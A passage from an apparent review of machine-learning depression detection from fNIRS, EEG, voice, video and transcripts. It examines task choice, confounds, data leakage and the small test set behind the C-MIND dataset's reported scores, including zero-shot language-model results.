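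The same gap appears in a three-way classifier by Diao and colleagues. The 2026 paper *Cross-Disease Classification of Depression, Bipolar Disorder, and Schizophrenia* reports that the classifier distinguished between people with MDD, people with schizophrenia and healthy people with 85.9% accuracy.

Japan nevertheless uses the test in ordinary care. The health ministry judged it suitable as "advanced medical care" in 2009, and its assessment that year put the patient's own cost at 13,000 yen. National insurance has covered the test since April 2014 to help distinguish between the causes of depressive symptoms. For coverage, according to a 2016 statement by the Japanese Society of Mood Disorders, the patient must already be in treatment for depression that has not responded, and must have symptoms that suggest bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. A neurologist or neurosurgeon at the same institution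 must also have ruled out a physical brain disease.

These patients are nearly the opposite of those in the seven-hospital study, whose diagnoses were not in doubt. The society issued its statement because some clinics were telling people they had bipolar disorder or depression from the scan alone. It called this practice contrary to medical principles.

In routine practice, the test has agreed with psychiatrists much less often than the research suggested. Nakamura and Nagamine (2025), in *Accuracy of functional near-infrared diffuse optical spectroscopy*, found that the test matched the clinical diagnosis in 38.2% of patients with MDD and 44.0% of those with bipolar disorder. Choosing at random among three disorders would match a third of the time. The study used existing inpatient records, and the clinicians had not used a research-grade diagnostic interview. Some of the mismatches may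 be the psychiatrists' errors, since clinicians agreed poorly on MDD in the DSM-5 field trials. But errors by psychiatrists would not by themselves show that the test is accurate, and no evidence from routine care does.

Better evidence may already exist in the reports that Japanese hospitals file with a ministry, which asks them to list every patient's diagnosis before and after the scan. Those reports could show how often the scan changes a diagnosis, but finding out whether the change was correct would require following the patients for years.

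### What else could weaken the signal?

The most basic problem is blood in the scalp, which the light crosses twice. An effortful task can raise heart rate and blood pressure and redden the forehead, which increases oxygenated haemoglobin in the scalp without any change in the brain. If depressed people, or people on antidepressants, have a weaker bodily reaction to effort, their measured brain response will look smaller. Blood pressure fluctuations also make signals from distant channels rise and fall together, which could be mistaken for connectivity.

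The usual remedy is to add detectors so close to the source that the light they pick up has hardly reached the brain, and to subtract what they record. Dong and colleagues' device had some source-detector pairs 1.5 cm apart, but their analysis used only those 3 cm apart. Another approach, time-domain fNIRS, sends out very short pulses and times the returning light, since light that arrives later has usually travelled deeper. Ho, Jing and colleagues (2026) have begun to apply it to depression in *Toward a visualized classifier for depression*.

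Talking and moving the head can shift the sensors, and talking also works the chewing muscle under the temporal channels. Husain and colleagues' best results came from those channels, and their patients produced fewer words than the controls (16.6 against 20.2). Repeating letters before and after the task only partly corrects for the effects of speech, because it moves the jaw a different amount than searching for words does. The number of words did not predict the signal within either group, so speech probably isn't the whole explanation.

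In Koike and colleagues' MDD group, by contrast, the best-fitting statistical models treated the number of words as influencing brain activity in most of the regions where the two were related. People may show less frontal activity simply because they produce fewer words. A fair test would compare patients and controls who produced the same number of words, or check whether the brain signal improves a prediction that already uses the word count.

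Hair blocks the light, and melanin in skin and hair absorbs it, so people with dark, thick hair or dark skin tend to give weaker recordings. Many studies discard poor recordings. Koike and colleagues started with 1,390 people and analysed 1,200, after removing measurements spoiled by movement or other faults. A clinic can't discard patients this way, so if poor recordings are more common in some ethnic groups, the test will serve those groups worse. The studies here took place in Japan, China, Korea and Singapore, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the test would be across the full range of skin colours.

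Medication affects the signal but doesn't seem to account for all of the difference. Koike and colleagues found weaker activity in patients on higher doses of sedatives and, in the MDD group, of antidepressants, but sicker patients tend to get higher doses, so the drugs may not be the cause. The best evidence that they aren't the whole cause comes from *A Longitudinal Functional Neuroimaging Study in Medication-Naïve Depression after Antidepressant Treatment* (Tomioka, Yamagata and colleagues, 2015), which studied patients who had never taken any. Before treatment began, their responses were weaker than those of healthy people at 20 channels. Shan and colleagues did not systematically record medication, so their classifier may partly have detected who was taking it.

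Brain responses also vary with age and sex, so poorly matched groups can create or hide a difference between patients and controls. In Koike and colleagues' healthy group, men had stronger responses than women in 12 of 16 regions, and activity changed with age in several regions. Lang, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *fNIRS Evaluation of Frontal and Temporal Cortex Activation by Verbal Fluency Task*, found no significant difference between healthy people and patients with both anxiety and depression during a verbal fluency task. But each group had only ten people, and the paper reports average ages of 58 to 62 for the patient groups and 32 for the controls, even though it describes the groups as age-matched and sets an upper age limit of 55.

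For use with individuals, the test must also give the same person similar results on different days. Koike and colleagues recorded some participants more than once and found that average activity did not drift between sessions. This suggests that the machine measures consistently, but individual results could still have varied while the average stayed the same. Husain and colleagues recorded each person once and list repeat measurements among the work still to do.

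The last threat is selecting features before dividing people into training and test sets. Chen and colleagues computed 630 fNIRS features per person for C-MIND. Even if none were related to depression, about 30 would differ between patients and controls at the usual significance threshold. A researcher who picks those 30 using everyone's data has already used the test labels, so the classifier will appear to work on new people even though the features are noise. To avoid this, researchers have to repeat the selection inside each training set, as nested cross-validation allows. Keeping each person's recordings in the same set does not prevent the error, because the test labels still influence which features are chosen.

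### Electrical recordings

The other common brain signal in this field is EEG, which measures the tiny voltages produced when many neurons in the cortex are active in step. EEG tracks these changes within thousandths of a second, while fNIRS relies on slower changes in the blood. But the skull blurs the voltages, which makes it harder to tell which part of the brain they came from. Blinks and tense jaw muscles also produce voltages far larger than the brain's, so EEG is difficult to record while someone is talking.

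The best-known EEG marker of depression is an imbalance in alpha waves between the left and right frontal lobes. However, van der Vinne, Vollebregt and colleagues (2017) pooled the available studies in *Frontal alpha asymmetry as a diagnostic marker in depression* and found no significant difference in this imbalance between depressed people and controls. The alpha result from Tao and colleagues concerned the strength of the waves, not the imbalance.

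Studies of classifiers that combine many EEG features often report very high accuracy, but much of it can come from how the researchers divide the data. They usually cut each recording into segments of a few seconds. Brain rhythms are distinctive enough to identify people, so assigning segments to training and test sets at random causes the same kind of leakage that Yeh and colleagues demonstrated with voices. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, compared random assignment with holding out whole people. On one Alzheimer's dataset and one epileptic seizure dataset, random assignment greatly overstated how well the models worked on new people, and most of the published studies they surveyed had used it. Neither dataset concerned depression, but EEG classifiers for depression are open to the same error, and their reported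 accuracy means little unless the researchers kept all of each person's segments in the same set.

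## What do interviews, picture description and verbal fluency tasks bring out?

fNIRS studies of depression usually rely on a verbal fluency task, while most of the voice, transcript and video results come from interviews. The choice matters because a recording can show a symptom only if the person is doing something that the symptom affects. Slow word retrieval is easy to miss in a chat about favourite foods, but hard to hide when someone has 40 seconds to name vegetables.

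### Interviews: memory, emotion and disclosure

People asked in an interview to describe the event that made them angriest have to recall it, put it in order, find words for the feeling and decide how much to reveal. Depression should make the memory vaguer, the words more negative, the pauses longer and the smiles rarer, so the transcript, audio and video can each record part of the change. fNIRS is less suited to this task because answers vary in length and topic and the blood response it measures is slow.

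Behavioural studies support much of this, though the differences in word choice and memory are small to moderate. Contrary to expectation, depressed people don't always say less. Tao and colleagues cite a study of 118 people in which those with higher depression scores used more words when telling positive or negative stories, but not neutral ones.

How long people talk also depends on the question. For *Speech-based Clinical Depression Screening*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that built C-MIND, recorded 270 people in Beijing, 152 of them with depression. Psychiatrists gave each person the MINI, a short structured diagnostic interview. A chatbot then asked about the symptoms on the Hamilton scale, and everyone read the same neutral passage aloud. *Depression Markers in Speech* (2026) gives comparable figures for ANDROIDS, in which Italians answered questions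 about everyday life and read a fable by Aesop.

| Task | Depressed (average seconds) | Not depressed (average seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, psychiatrist asks about symptoms | 242.6 | 72.1 |
| Beijing, chatbot asks about symptoms | 302.8 | 103.4 |
| Beijing, reading | 53.1 | 60.0 |
| ANDROIDS, questions about everyday life | 198.8 | 268.0 |
| ANDROIDS, reading | 52.9 | 47.4 |

Patients in Beijing spoke about three times as long as controls when asked about symptoms, presumably because the controls had few to describe. The Italian patients spoke for less time than their controls when asked about everyday life. A model that learned from the Beijing interviews that long answers indicate depression would mix up the Italian patients and controls. The Italian patients also took longer than controls to read aloud, as slowed speech would predict, but the Beijing patients took less time because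 some grew tired and stopped early.

Researchers can reduce these differences by asking for a minimum amount of speech. Cohen and colleagues' virtual interviewer, Tina, asked 68 people whether they had hope, secrets, anger, fear and emotional pain, and how each felt. If someone spoke for less than a minute on a topic, the software prompted them up to twice to say more. Sessions with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more averaged 912 words, compared with 925 for all sessions. Voice features reached an AUC of only 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.78), but with just 15 depressed sessions, the low AUC could have many causes.

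People may also be more candid with a virtual interviewer. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt more comfortable disclosing personal information to an agent described as autonomous than to one described as controlled by a human.

The evidence is less clear on whether interviewers should ask about happy or unhappy subjects. MODMA has six positive, six neutral and six negative questions, and the voice model that Tao and colleagues tested did slightly worse with neutral questions (an average F1 of 82.1%) than with positive (84.4%) or negative ones (85.0%). They report p-values below 0.001 for the advantage of positive and negative questions over neutral ones, and conclude that the intensity of an emotion matters more than whether it is pleasant.

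Those p-values come from comparing 50 training runs on the same 52 people, and enough reruns would make almost any difference significant. The result therefore shows only that these people's emotional answers were slightly easier to classify, which may not hold for other people. Classifying one more person correctly raises accuracy by about two percentage points, nearly the size of the whole effect.

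### Picture description: the same content for everyone

In a picture description task, all participants describe the same image. They have to scan it, choose what to mention, find the words and organise them, but they don't need to recall anything personal. Researchers expect depressed people to mention fewer details, interpret the scene more negatively, and sound and look less expressive. A transcript can record the details and the interpretation, while audio and video record how expressive the speaker sounds and looks.

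What a picture description task measures depends on its instructions. *PROCESS-2* (2026), a dataset for detecting early cognitive impairment, uses the "Cookie Theft" picture, a busy kitchen scene. Participants describe it without a strict time limit, usually for 60 to 75 seconds. In C-MIND, Chen and colleagues showed people a cat, a car accident and a spaceship, and asked what thoughts or feelings each picture gave them. They also told participants to talk only about the picture. This task is closer to an emotional interview on a fixed topic than to plain description. The car accident is also a poor test of negative interpretation, since it has few positive interpretations.

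Picture description has the weakest behavioural evidence of the three tasks. Chen and colleagues write that depressed people may show a negative bias or give limited detail, but the study they cite tested how well people with mild symptoms recognise pictures they have seen before, not how they describe them. Picture description produced C-MIND's highest single score, so something in those recordings separates the groups, but nobody seems to have shown that the difference comes from negative interpretation.

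Results from interviews can't substitute for results from picture description. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026), which concerns a language disorder caused by brain damage, cites a study in which the same speakers' measures from picture description and conversation correlated only moderately or weakly. Depression may be different, but there is no reason to assume that someone who gives vague answers about their life will also describe a picture vaguely.

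### Verbal fluency: finding words against the clock

In a verbal fluency task, people name words that belong to a category such as animals (category fluency) or begin with a letter such as P (letter fluency). C-MIND uses four categories (four-legged animals, fruits, cities and vegetables) and allows 40 seconds for each.

To do well on a verbal fluency task, people have to retrieve words quickly, remember which ones they have said and move on when they run out of words in a subgroup such as farm animals. This self-management is part of executive function. *The association of mood disorders and mild cognitive impairment with language performance* (2026) describes letter fluency as relying more on strategic search and category fluency more on memory.

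In a verbal fluency task, depression should produce fewer words, longer gaps between them and perhaps more repetition. Audio records the gaps. A transcript gives the word count but loses the timing unless it has time stamps. The task's fixed start and finish also suit fNIRS, which needs a clear baseline. Video has the least obvious role because the task gives people little reason to show emotion.

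There is strong evidence that depressed people do worse on verbal fluency tasks. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* (Snyder, Miyake and Hankin, 2015) summarises a meta-analysis of 113 studies with 7,707 participants. People with MDD scored 0.70 standard deviations lower than controls on category fluency and 0.46 lower on letter fluency. By the same calculation as for word counts, a randomly chosen depressed person would name fewer words than a randomly chosen control about 69% of the time for categories and 63% for letters. The category figure is the same as for negative emotion words, and is far too low for diagnosis by itself.

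The gap between category and letter fluency may be partly an artefact of the method used. Another meta-analysis, of 42 studies with 2,206 participants, also found a larger deficit in category fluency with the usual method, but the two deficits were about equal with a stricter one.

### A problem with words, or general slowness?

The same 42-study meta-analysis compared fluency with psychomotor speed, which is how fast people perform simple mental and physical tasks. Neither fluency deficit was out of proportion to the loss of speed in depressed people, whereas fluency was disproportionately poor in people with frontal lobe injuries. Depressed people may therefore name fewer animals mainly because they are slower in general.

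Nuño, Gómez-Benito and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Executive Function and Information Processing Speed*, call this the processing speed hypothesis. Under the rival cognitive effort hypothesis, depressed people struggle mainly when a task is demanding. *Differences in Selective Attention and Inhibitory Control* supports general slowing, since patients reacted more slowly whether or not a trial required executive control. On one of the two tests, though, the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

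Slowing is probably only part of the explanation. *Exploration of Major Cognitive Deficits in Medication-Free Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* tested 162 patients and 142 controls and found that the executive deficit remained after accounting for speed, attention and memory. In that study, slowness was associated with the severity of the current episode, and executive function with the total time a person had been ill. The reaction-time study, however, found no relationship between speed and severity. It's therefore uncertain whether a patient's fluency score would rise as they got better.

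There is better evidence that some cognitive deficits outlast a depressive episode. *Cognitive function following a major depressive episode* pooled 252 studies and found that people in remission still did worse than healthy people on 55 of 75 measures, including some of processing speed and executive function.

Poor fluency isn't specific to depression either. In the meta-analyses that Snyder and colleagues collect, the average category fluency deficit was 1.28 in schizophrenia and 0.67 in bipolar disorder. The bipolar figure is almost the same as the one for MDD, even though most of the bipolar studies tested people between episodes. In older people, early cognitive decline is another possible cause of a low score, and PROCESS-2 uses the same kind of task to look for it.

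### Different tasks, same people

Tasks can be compared fairly only if the same people do all of them. Chen, Xu and colleagues did this in Beijing and tested their models on speakers not used in training. They took five ten-second clips from each recording so that a model could not rely on how long someone had talked. With features from HuBERT, a pretrained speech network similar to wav2vec 2.0, accuracy was 91.5% for the psychiatric interview, 94.1% for the chatbot and 84.1% for reading. With eGeMAPS features, it was 77.6%, 79.2% and 72.4%.

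Conversation worked better than reading, but both conversations were about symptoms, and the psychiatrists used the MINI to verify the diagnosis. HuBERT features can reflect words as well as sound. Conventional acoustic features showed the same ranking, with gaps of 5 to 17 points, but even those would differ between a patient's long account of insomnia and a control's series of short denials. Everybody read the same words in the reading task, so that result suggests that the voice carries some information about depression without any disclosure, unless the clinic patients and community volunteers differed in some other audible way.

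Free speech may lose its advantage when it doesn't reveal symptoms. Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of speech elicitation tasks for machine learning-based depression classification*, recorded 48 people with clinical depression, 48 with milder symptoms and 48 without depression. Participants read neutral texts and scripted depressive statements, and made up their own anti-depressive statements. Half also read scripted anti-depressive statements.

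The made-up statements did no better than the other recordings, although Bauer and colleagues had expected them to work best. The only significant difference was that reading neutral material worked better than reading depressive statements. Bauer and colleagues suggest that depressive material makes everyone sound more alike. With 144 people, they could have missed modest differences between the other tasks.

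Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Efficacy of MultiModal AI Methods in Screening for Major Depressive Disorder*, compared answering questions with mental imagery description, which means describing images with the help of hint words. A tablet recorded 89 people, and a neural network classified short clips of their voices and facial movements. It correctly flagged 79.1% of the depressed group's clips from the question task and 57.0% from the imagery task. Specificity was about 85% for both tasks.

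The advantage of questions over images was less certain when classifying people than when classifying clips. Sensitivity per person was 75% with questions and 60% with images, a difference of about six patients that was not statistically significant. All the questions were about symptoms, so the comparison is again between talk about symptoms and other talk. The comparison group of 48 people included ten inpatients diagnosed with MDD who had no current symptoms, which makes the groups harder to interpret.

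Transcripts should depend most on the topic, and one comparison is consistent with this. In *Speech and Text Foundation Models for Depression Detection*, Gómez-Zaragozá, Marín-Morales and colleagues (2025) tested models on an extended version of the English DAIC interviews and on casual conversations in Spanish. Speech models had an F1 score of about 0.60 on both, while text models scored 0.70 on the interviews and 0.45 on the conversations. The two datasets had different participants and languages, which could also explain the drop.

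### What a fixed task gives up

Reading, picture description and verbal fluency tasks give everyone the same material. This makes recordings easier to compare and prevents an interviewer's follow-up questions from revealing who is depressed. But the tasks leave out most of what a clinician would ask about. A patient reading a fable aloud has no opportunity to mention guilt or thoughts of death, and a low verbal fluency score is not a symptom people seek treatment for.

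Fixed tasks look most useful for people who play down their symptoms, because the tasks don't depend on disclosure. They do require cooperation, and Chen, Xu and colleagues noticed some patients becoming impatient as they read. The researchers consider it inhumane to upset depressed people with negative topics just to obtain better data, which is an argument against some interviews.

One compromise is to fix the questions and leave the answers free. C-MIND shows its questions on a screen, with no interviewer to ask follow-ups, and people still talk about their own lives. A script is less reliable when a person reads it. *Depression Markers in Speech* describes the ANDROIDS questions as the same for everyone and in the same order, but models given only the interviewers' words get near-perfect scores, which raises doubts about that.

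### Repetition, education and language

Fixed tasks are easy to repeat, which makes them useful for tracking treatment, but people can improve through practice alone. Someone who names vegetables every month may remember last month's list, and a picture is more familiar the second time. Interviews have a similar problem because people become practised at telling the same stories. A study of recovery therefore needs a comparison group that repeats the tasks on the same schedule.

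Changing the letter or category reduces practice effects but can alter the difficulty. Psychologists commonly use the letter sets C, F, L and F, A, S, and a meta-analysis of healthy people found that the first is harder. A patient who switched from C, F, L to F, A, S could appear to improve without any change in mood.

Age and education also affect letter fluency. In the Beijing sample, 33% of patients and 23% of controls had 12 years of education or less. Chen, Xu and colleagues report no significant difference, but the gap could still help a model that had learned to recognise hesitant reading. Chen and colleagues' summary of the C-MIND participants gives age and sex but not education, which matters because the dataset includes four fluency tests.

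Letter fluency is also hard to transfer to a language without an alphabet. Lang and colleagues asked Chinese participants to build phrases from simple words such as "sky", "earth" and "big", which tests something different from finding words that begin with P. Categories such as fruit translate more easily, but the number of familiar fruits and the time needed to say their names still vary between languages. Clinics would need separate norms for each language, and someone tested in their second language might score low for reasons unrelated to depression.

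## Which signal does best when the same people give all four?

The fairest way to compare the four signals is to record them all from the same people at the same time. Chen and colleagues' C-MIND, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, has audio, video, transcripts and fNIRS from all its participants. In its main results, audio performs best, followed by video, with transcripts and fNIRS well behind.

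### How C-MIND works

Chen and colleagues recruited participants between December 2022 and April 2025 at Yuquan Hospital, part of Tsinghua University. A chief psychiatrist and an associate chief psychiatrist, each with over ten years' experience, interviewed everyone face to face and used the DSM-5 criteria to diagnose 86 people with MDD. The other 83 were healthy controls. Participants also filled in eight questionnaires, but the researchers used only the diagnosis as the label.

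Each person then sat in front of a screen in a quiet laboratory and took ten short tests. Three were interview questions about the event that had made them angriest, their most meaningful event and their favourite food. Three were pictures to talk about, and four were verbal fluency categories. People had 45 seconds for each question or picture and 40 seconds for each category, although the time for a category is 30 seconds in the instructions in the paper's appendix, followed by a ten-second rest.

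A studio microphone stood about 20 cm from the speaker, a camera filmed at 30 frames a second, and an fNIRS device recorded from the prefrontal cortex. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, and people corrected them by hand.

The researchers turned the recordings into two sets of features. The standard set used eGeMAPS for audio, OpenFace for video and DeBERTa, a fairly small pretrained language model, for transcripts. The second set came from three much larger models in Alibaba's Qwen family. No public pretrained model existed for fNIRS, so both sets used the same 630 numbers, based on seven summary statistics such as the mean and the range.

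They trained six kinds of classifier on each combination of features and task. Three were neural networks (LSTM, CNN and MLP). The others were a random forest, a support vector machine and k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which gives a new person the most common label among the most similar people in the training set. They kept a fifth of the participants for testing.

### The scores

Each cell in the table gives the highest macro-F1 of the six classifiers, in per cent, with the median in brackets.

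| Signal and features | Interview | Picture description | Verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, eGeMAPS | 91.2 (84.7) | 94.1 (86.7) | 88.2 (80.8) |
| Audio, Qwen2-Audio | 78.4 (70.9) | 79.4 (72.0) | 82.3 (76.7) |
| Video, OpenFace | 73.3 (71.9) | 75.5 (70.9) | 75.4 (72.1) |
| Video, Qwen2.5-VL | 85.3 (83.8) | 88.2 (84.3) | 85.3 (80.0) |
| Transcript, DeBERTa | 64.3 (55.2) | 66.4 (54.2) | 62.6 (56.5) |
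| Transcript, Qwen3 | 64.7 (61.1) | 68.4 (67.5) | 76.1 (60.7) |
| fNIRS, summary statistics | 73.5 (62.0) | 73.3 (60.4) | 75.4 (63.3) |

The best scores are 94.1 for audio, 88.2 for video, 76.1 for transcripts and 75.4 for fNIRS. The medians are a better guide to how well each signal usually does, because the best score sometimes comes from one classifier that scores well above the others. For example, with Qwen3 features from the verbal fluency transcripts, k-NN scored 76.1 and the other five classifiers scored between 53.8 and 64.2.

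Overall, Chen and colleagues' results don't support a ranking of the three tasks, although picture description produced the highest single score and they call it the most effective. They tested 42 combinations of features and classifier on each task. Picture description came first in 14, verbal fluency in 14 and the interview in 13, with one tie. The average scores were 70.0 for picture description and 69.4 for each of the other two.

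Even for audio alone, the best task depends on the features and the classifier. With eGeMAPS features, the interview gave the best results for four of the six classifiers and picture description for the other two. With Qwen2-Audio features, verbal fluency was best for four classifiers and the interview for none.

### How much can 34 people show?

The published figures are consistent with a test set of only 17 patients and 17 controls, so the scores are less precise than they look. On those counts, the best system, k-NN with eGeMAPS features from picture descriptions, correctly classified 15 of the 17 patients (88% sensitivity) and all 17 controls (100% specificity).

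The best audio system classified 32 of 34 people correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of roughly 80% to 99%. The best video system classified 30 of 34 correctly, with an interval of about 73% to 97%. The two systems differ by only two people, and their intervals overlap from about 80% to 97%.

Choosing the highest score makes the 94% look even better. There are 126 scores (seven sets of features, three tasks and six classifiers), and 18 of them use eGeMAPS. A system with a long-run accuracy of 85% would classify at least 32 of 34 people correctly about once in ten tries. The 18 eGeMAPS systems aren't independent, because they were all scored on the same recordings, but at least one very high score among them would not be surprising.

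Repeating the experiment did not solve this problem, because the same 34 people were almost certainly in the test set every time. Chen and colleagues report averages over five runs with different random seeds, which could have split the participants differently. But the accuracies for k-NN and the support vector machine are all whole multiples of 1/34, which would be very unlikely if they were averages over five different groups of people.

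The repeated runs therefore show how much the score varies from one training run to another, but not how much it would change with other participants. The number of runs also seems to differ between classifiers. The LSTM accuracies are consistent with five runs on 34 people, while those for the CNN, the MLP and the random forest are consistent with only three.

Rankings are unstable even with a somewhat larger test set. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 simple systems on E-DAIC, whose official test set has 56 people. The system that did best in cross-validation on the other 219 participants came 20th on the test set, and the test-set winner had come 41st in cross-validation. When they redrew the test participants at random 4,000 times, allowing repeats, the test-set winner came first in only 32% of the redrawn sets.

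### Are audio and video the most informative?

Chen and colleagues conclude that audio and video are the most informative signals. Both outperformed transcripts fairly consistently in this test set. Across the 18 combinations of task and classifier, eGeMAPS audio features beat Qwen3 transcript features 17 times and tied once. The average gap was about 20 points, or seven people out of 34.

The evidence is weaker if we compare only the best system for each signal. The best audio system classified 32 people correctly, and the best transcript system classified 26 correctly. A paired test, which uses only the people whom exactly one of the two systems classified correctly, would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how much the systems' errors overlap. This range doesn't account for having picked the best of many systems.

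Audio and video's lead was also far smaller when Chen and colleagues combined the three tasks than in the individual tests. With standard features, audio scored 73.0, video 73.2, transcripts 68.2 and fNIRS 66.3. With large-model features, audio scored 75.4, video 77.3, transcripts 66.1 and fNIRS 66.4. The best combinations of signals scored only about three points higher than video alone.

Whether audio or video does better depends on the features. Averaged over tasks and classifiers, eGeMAPS audio scored 83.0 and OpenFace video 71.1. With features from the large models, audio scored 72.1 and video 81.6. Qwen2-Audio's features also represent words and background sounds, which may dilute the useful information about the voice. The large video model may benefit from information about appearance.

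Patients spoke more slowly than controls and for longer, averaging 172 seconds against 125. A classifier can reasonably use slow speech, because it is a sign of depression. Using recording length is more worrying, because length may partly reflect how the recordings were started, stopped and trimmed.

Recording length could affect nearly all the features. For the large models, Chen and colleagues kept the highest value of each feature over the whole recording, and a longer recording gives more chances of a high value. The OpenFace and fNIRS statistics include the minimum, maximum and range, which length affects in the same way. Training a classifier on recording length alone, or cutting all the recordings to the same length before extracting features, would be a useful check.

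Some recordings also seem to be missing. The paper's overall average of 152 seconds fits a sample with about 58% patients, but the actual share is 51%. The instructions for the language models also include a marker for missing tests. If controls were missing more tests than patients, and the classifiers received blanks for those tests, the blanks could have revealed the diagnosis.

The low fNIRS scores are weak evidence of how informative brain activity is, because the test left out information that proved useful in other studies. The seven statistics do not record when the response rises, although earlier studies used its timing to separate disorders. They also describe each channel separately, so they omit connectivity, which contributed more than the size of the response in the study by Shan and colleagues. The device covered only the prefrontal cortex, whereas Husain and colleagues got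 their best results from the temporal region.

Husain and colleagues correctly classified about three-quarters of their patients and controls using one number per person. C-MIND's best fNIRS score is about the same, using 630 numbers per person. Most of those numbers are probably noise, which some classifiers handle badly. In the verbal fluency task, the random forest scored 75.4 and the support vector machine 46.9. In the interview task, k-NN identified only two of the 17 patients from fNIRS, though it produced the best audio result.

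Pretrained models for fNIRS now exist, but they are small. *Towards fNIRS foundation models* (Posso-Murillo, 2026) describes GeoNIRS, which was trained on 827 hours of recordings, less than 5% of the amount used for some EEG models. Posso-Murillo has since assembled 1,955 hours from 67 public datasets. The part intended for pretraining covers healthy people and people with conditions such as stroke and Parkinson's disease, but no group with depression is listed. A pretrained model might not help much, since the large audio model did worse than eGeMAPS on C-MIND.

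### Can language models diagnose from the transcripts?

Chen and colleagues also used seven language models to assess the participants for depression, without training the models on C-MIND. Six received only the transcripts of the ten tests. The seventh, Qwen2.5-Omni, also received the audio and video.

The researchers tried three kinds of instruction: one asking for a direct answer, one asking for free step-by-step reasoning, and one adding psychiatric guidance. The guidance covered what each task tests and how depressed people tend to respond, for example by listing fewer items or describing a picture more simply and negatively. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent for the zero-shot setting, in which the models received no labelled examples.

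| Model | Direct answer | Free reasoning | Psychiatric guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.4 | 49.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3, non-thinking mode | 53.9 | 55.1 | 57.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.2 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3, thinking mode | 55.9 | 57.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.3 | 45.4 | 46.4 |

All seven models did better with psychiatric guidance than with free reasoning, and the six that read only transcripts also did better with guidance than when they answered directly. But the gains are small when counted in participants. The published figures fit a test on 33 people, 19 patients and 14 controls, repeated three times. GPT-4o classified 20 of the 33 correctly with guidance, compared with just under 18 when it answered directly. Labelling everyone as depressed would have been correct for 19, although the macro-F1 would have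 been only 37.

Chen and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 60.5 as the best result for a transcript-based model with psychiatric guidance, but their table lists 61.6 for Qwen3 in thinking mode. The difference amounts to less than one person, so it doesn't show that either model is better.

Giving the models one depressed and one healthy example had mixed effects. OpenAI's o3 scored 64.1 with examples and free reasoning, the highest in the experiment, and 61.1 with psychiatric guidance. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 60.4 to 37.9 when asked to reason freely about the examples, because it classified almost everyone as depressed.

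Qwen2.5-Omni, the multimodal model, had the highest score of all seven models when it answered directly without examples. It came last in four of the other five settings and second to last in the fifth. These results contradict Chen and colleagues' conclusion that it "consistently underperforms across all prompting settings".

They suggest that general-purpose multimodal models can't yet make good use of non-verbal cues. That may be true, but Omni's score fell by about 15 points when only the instructions changed, which looks more like a problem with reasoning or following instructions than with processing audio and video.

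These models date from May 2024 to April 2025 and are well out of date, so newer ones may do better. But better reasoning can't recover information that isn't in the transcripts, which consisted largely of people's thoughts about a cat and lists of vegetables.

### Other comparisons on the same people

No other dataset here has all four signals, but several studies compare two or three in the same people. Their rankings of the signals differ.

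Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing anxiety and depression in cancer patients*, recorded hospital patients in Wuhan who read passages aloud and answered questions. Audio, text and video predicted a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more about equally well, with AUCs of 0.79, 0.77 and 0.77. Everyone in the study had cancer, so distinguishing hospital patients from healthy volunteers could not have improved the results, as it might have in C-MIND.

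In *AdoDAS* (2026), a challenge for researchers working on adolescent mental health, the organisers' baseline system did slightly better with video (AUC 0.675) than with audio (AUC 0.650), averaged over depression, anxiety and stress. The baseline did not use text.

Audio was the most accurate signal in an older study by Alghowinem and colleagues, which *An historical overview of artificial intelligence for diagnosis of major depressive disorder* summarises. Accuracy in distinguishing 30 severely depressed patients from 30 healthy controls was 83% from audio, 73% from gaze and 63% from head movement. Like C-MIND, the study compared clear cases of depression with healthy people.

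Text is usually the best predictor of depression in DAIC-type interviews. *Dynamic Summary Generation for Interpretable Multimodal Depression Detection* (2026) found that text was the strongest single signal on E-DAIC, and *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* found that audio alone was less predictive than text on DAIC-WOZ. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a system that estimates PHQ-8 scores on E-DAIC. Almost all of its predictions stayed the same when the audio or video was shuffled between recordings, so it evidently relied on the words, though another system might learn more from the same audio and video.

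The lead is less clear in a stricter test. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026), in *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, removed the interviewer's words from DAIC-WOZ and kept test participants out of every stage of training. Macro-F1 was 0.45 for text and video, 0.48 for text and audio, and 0.53 for all three. Calling all 180 participants "not depressed" would score 0.41.

To see which signal mattered most, they shuffled one at a time in a system that used all three. Shuffling video reduced the AUC most, while shuffling text reduced macro-F1 most. But their text features may have been unusually weak, because they averaged the embeddings of everything a person said. The rest of the interview would have diluted a few sentences about feeling hopeless.

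Text has its largest lead on D-Vlog, the collection of YouTube video blogs. *DepressionAgent* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave a general-purpose multimodal model one signal at a time and had it weigh the evidence for and against depression. Accuracy was 89.6% from text, 57.1% from audio and 44.7% from video.

The video result reflects the method as much as the signal. The F1 score for the depressed group was zero, so the system did not correctly identify any depressed person from video. It used 64 frames per recording, and the recordings average about ten minutes, so it typically had one frame every nine seconds. At that rate, it would miss most smiles and nearly all movement.

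### Why does text lead elsewhere but not in C-MIND?

The most likely reason is that people were asked to talk about different things. DAIC interviews include questions about mood, sleep and past diagnoses, and text models give much higher scores to the parts of an interview that mention symptoms. The ten C-MIND tests cover anger, a meaningful event, food, three pictures and four categories, so a depressed person can complete them all without mentioning a symptom.

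C-MIND also has less text. Its participants said about 445 words on average, and many of those were items in the verbal fluency lists. *Machine Learning for Multimodal Mental Health Detection*, a systematic review, found that text was more informative than audio or video in several studies. The exceptions included a study that used audio clips of less than ten seconds and another that used Chinese speech. A short clip has few words, but the voice may still sound slow or flat.

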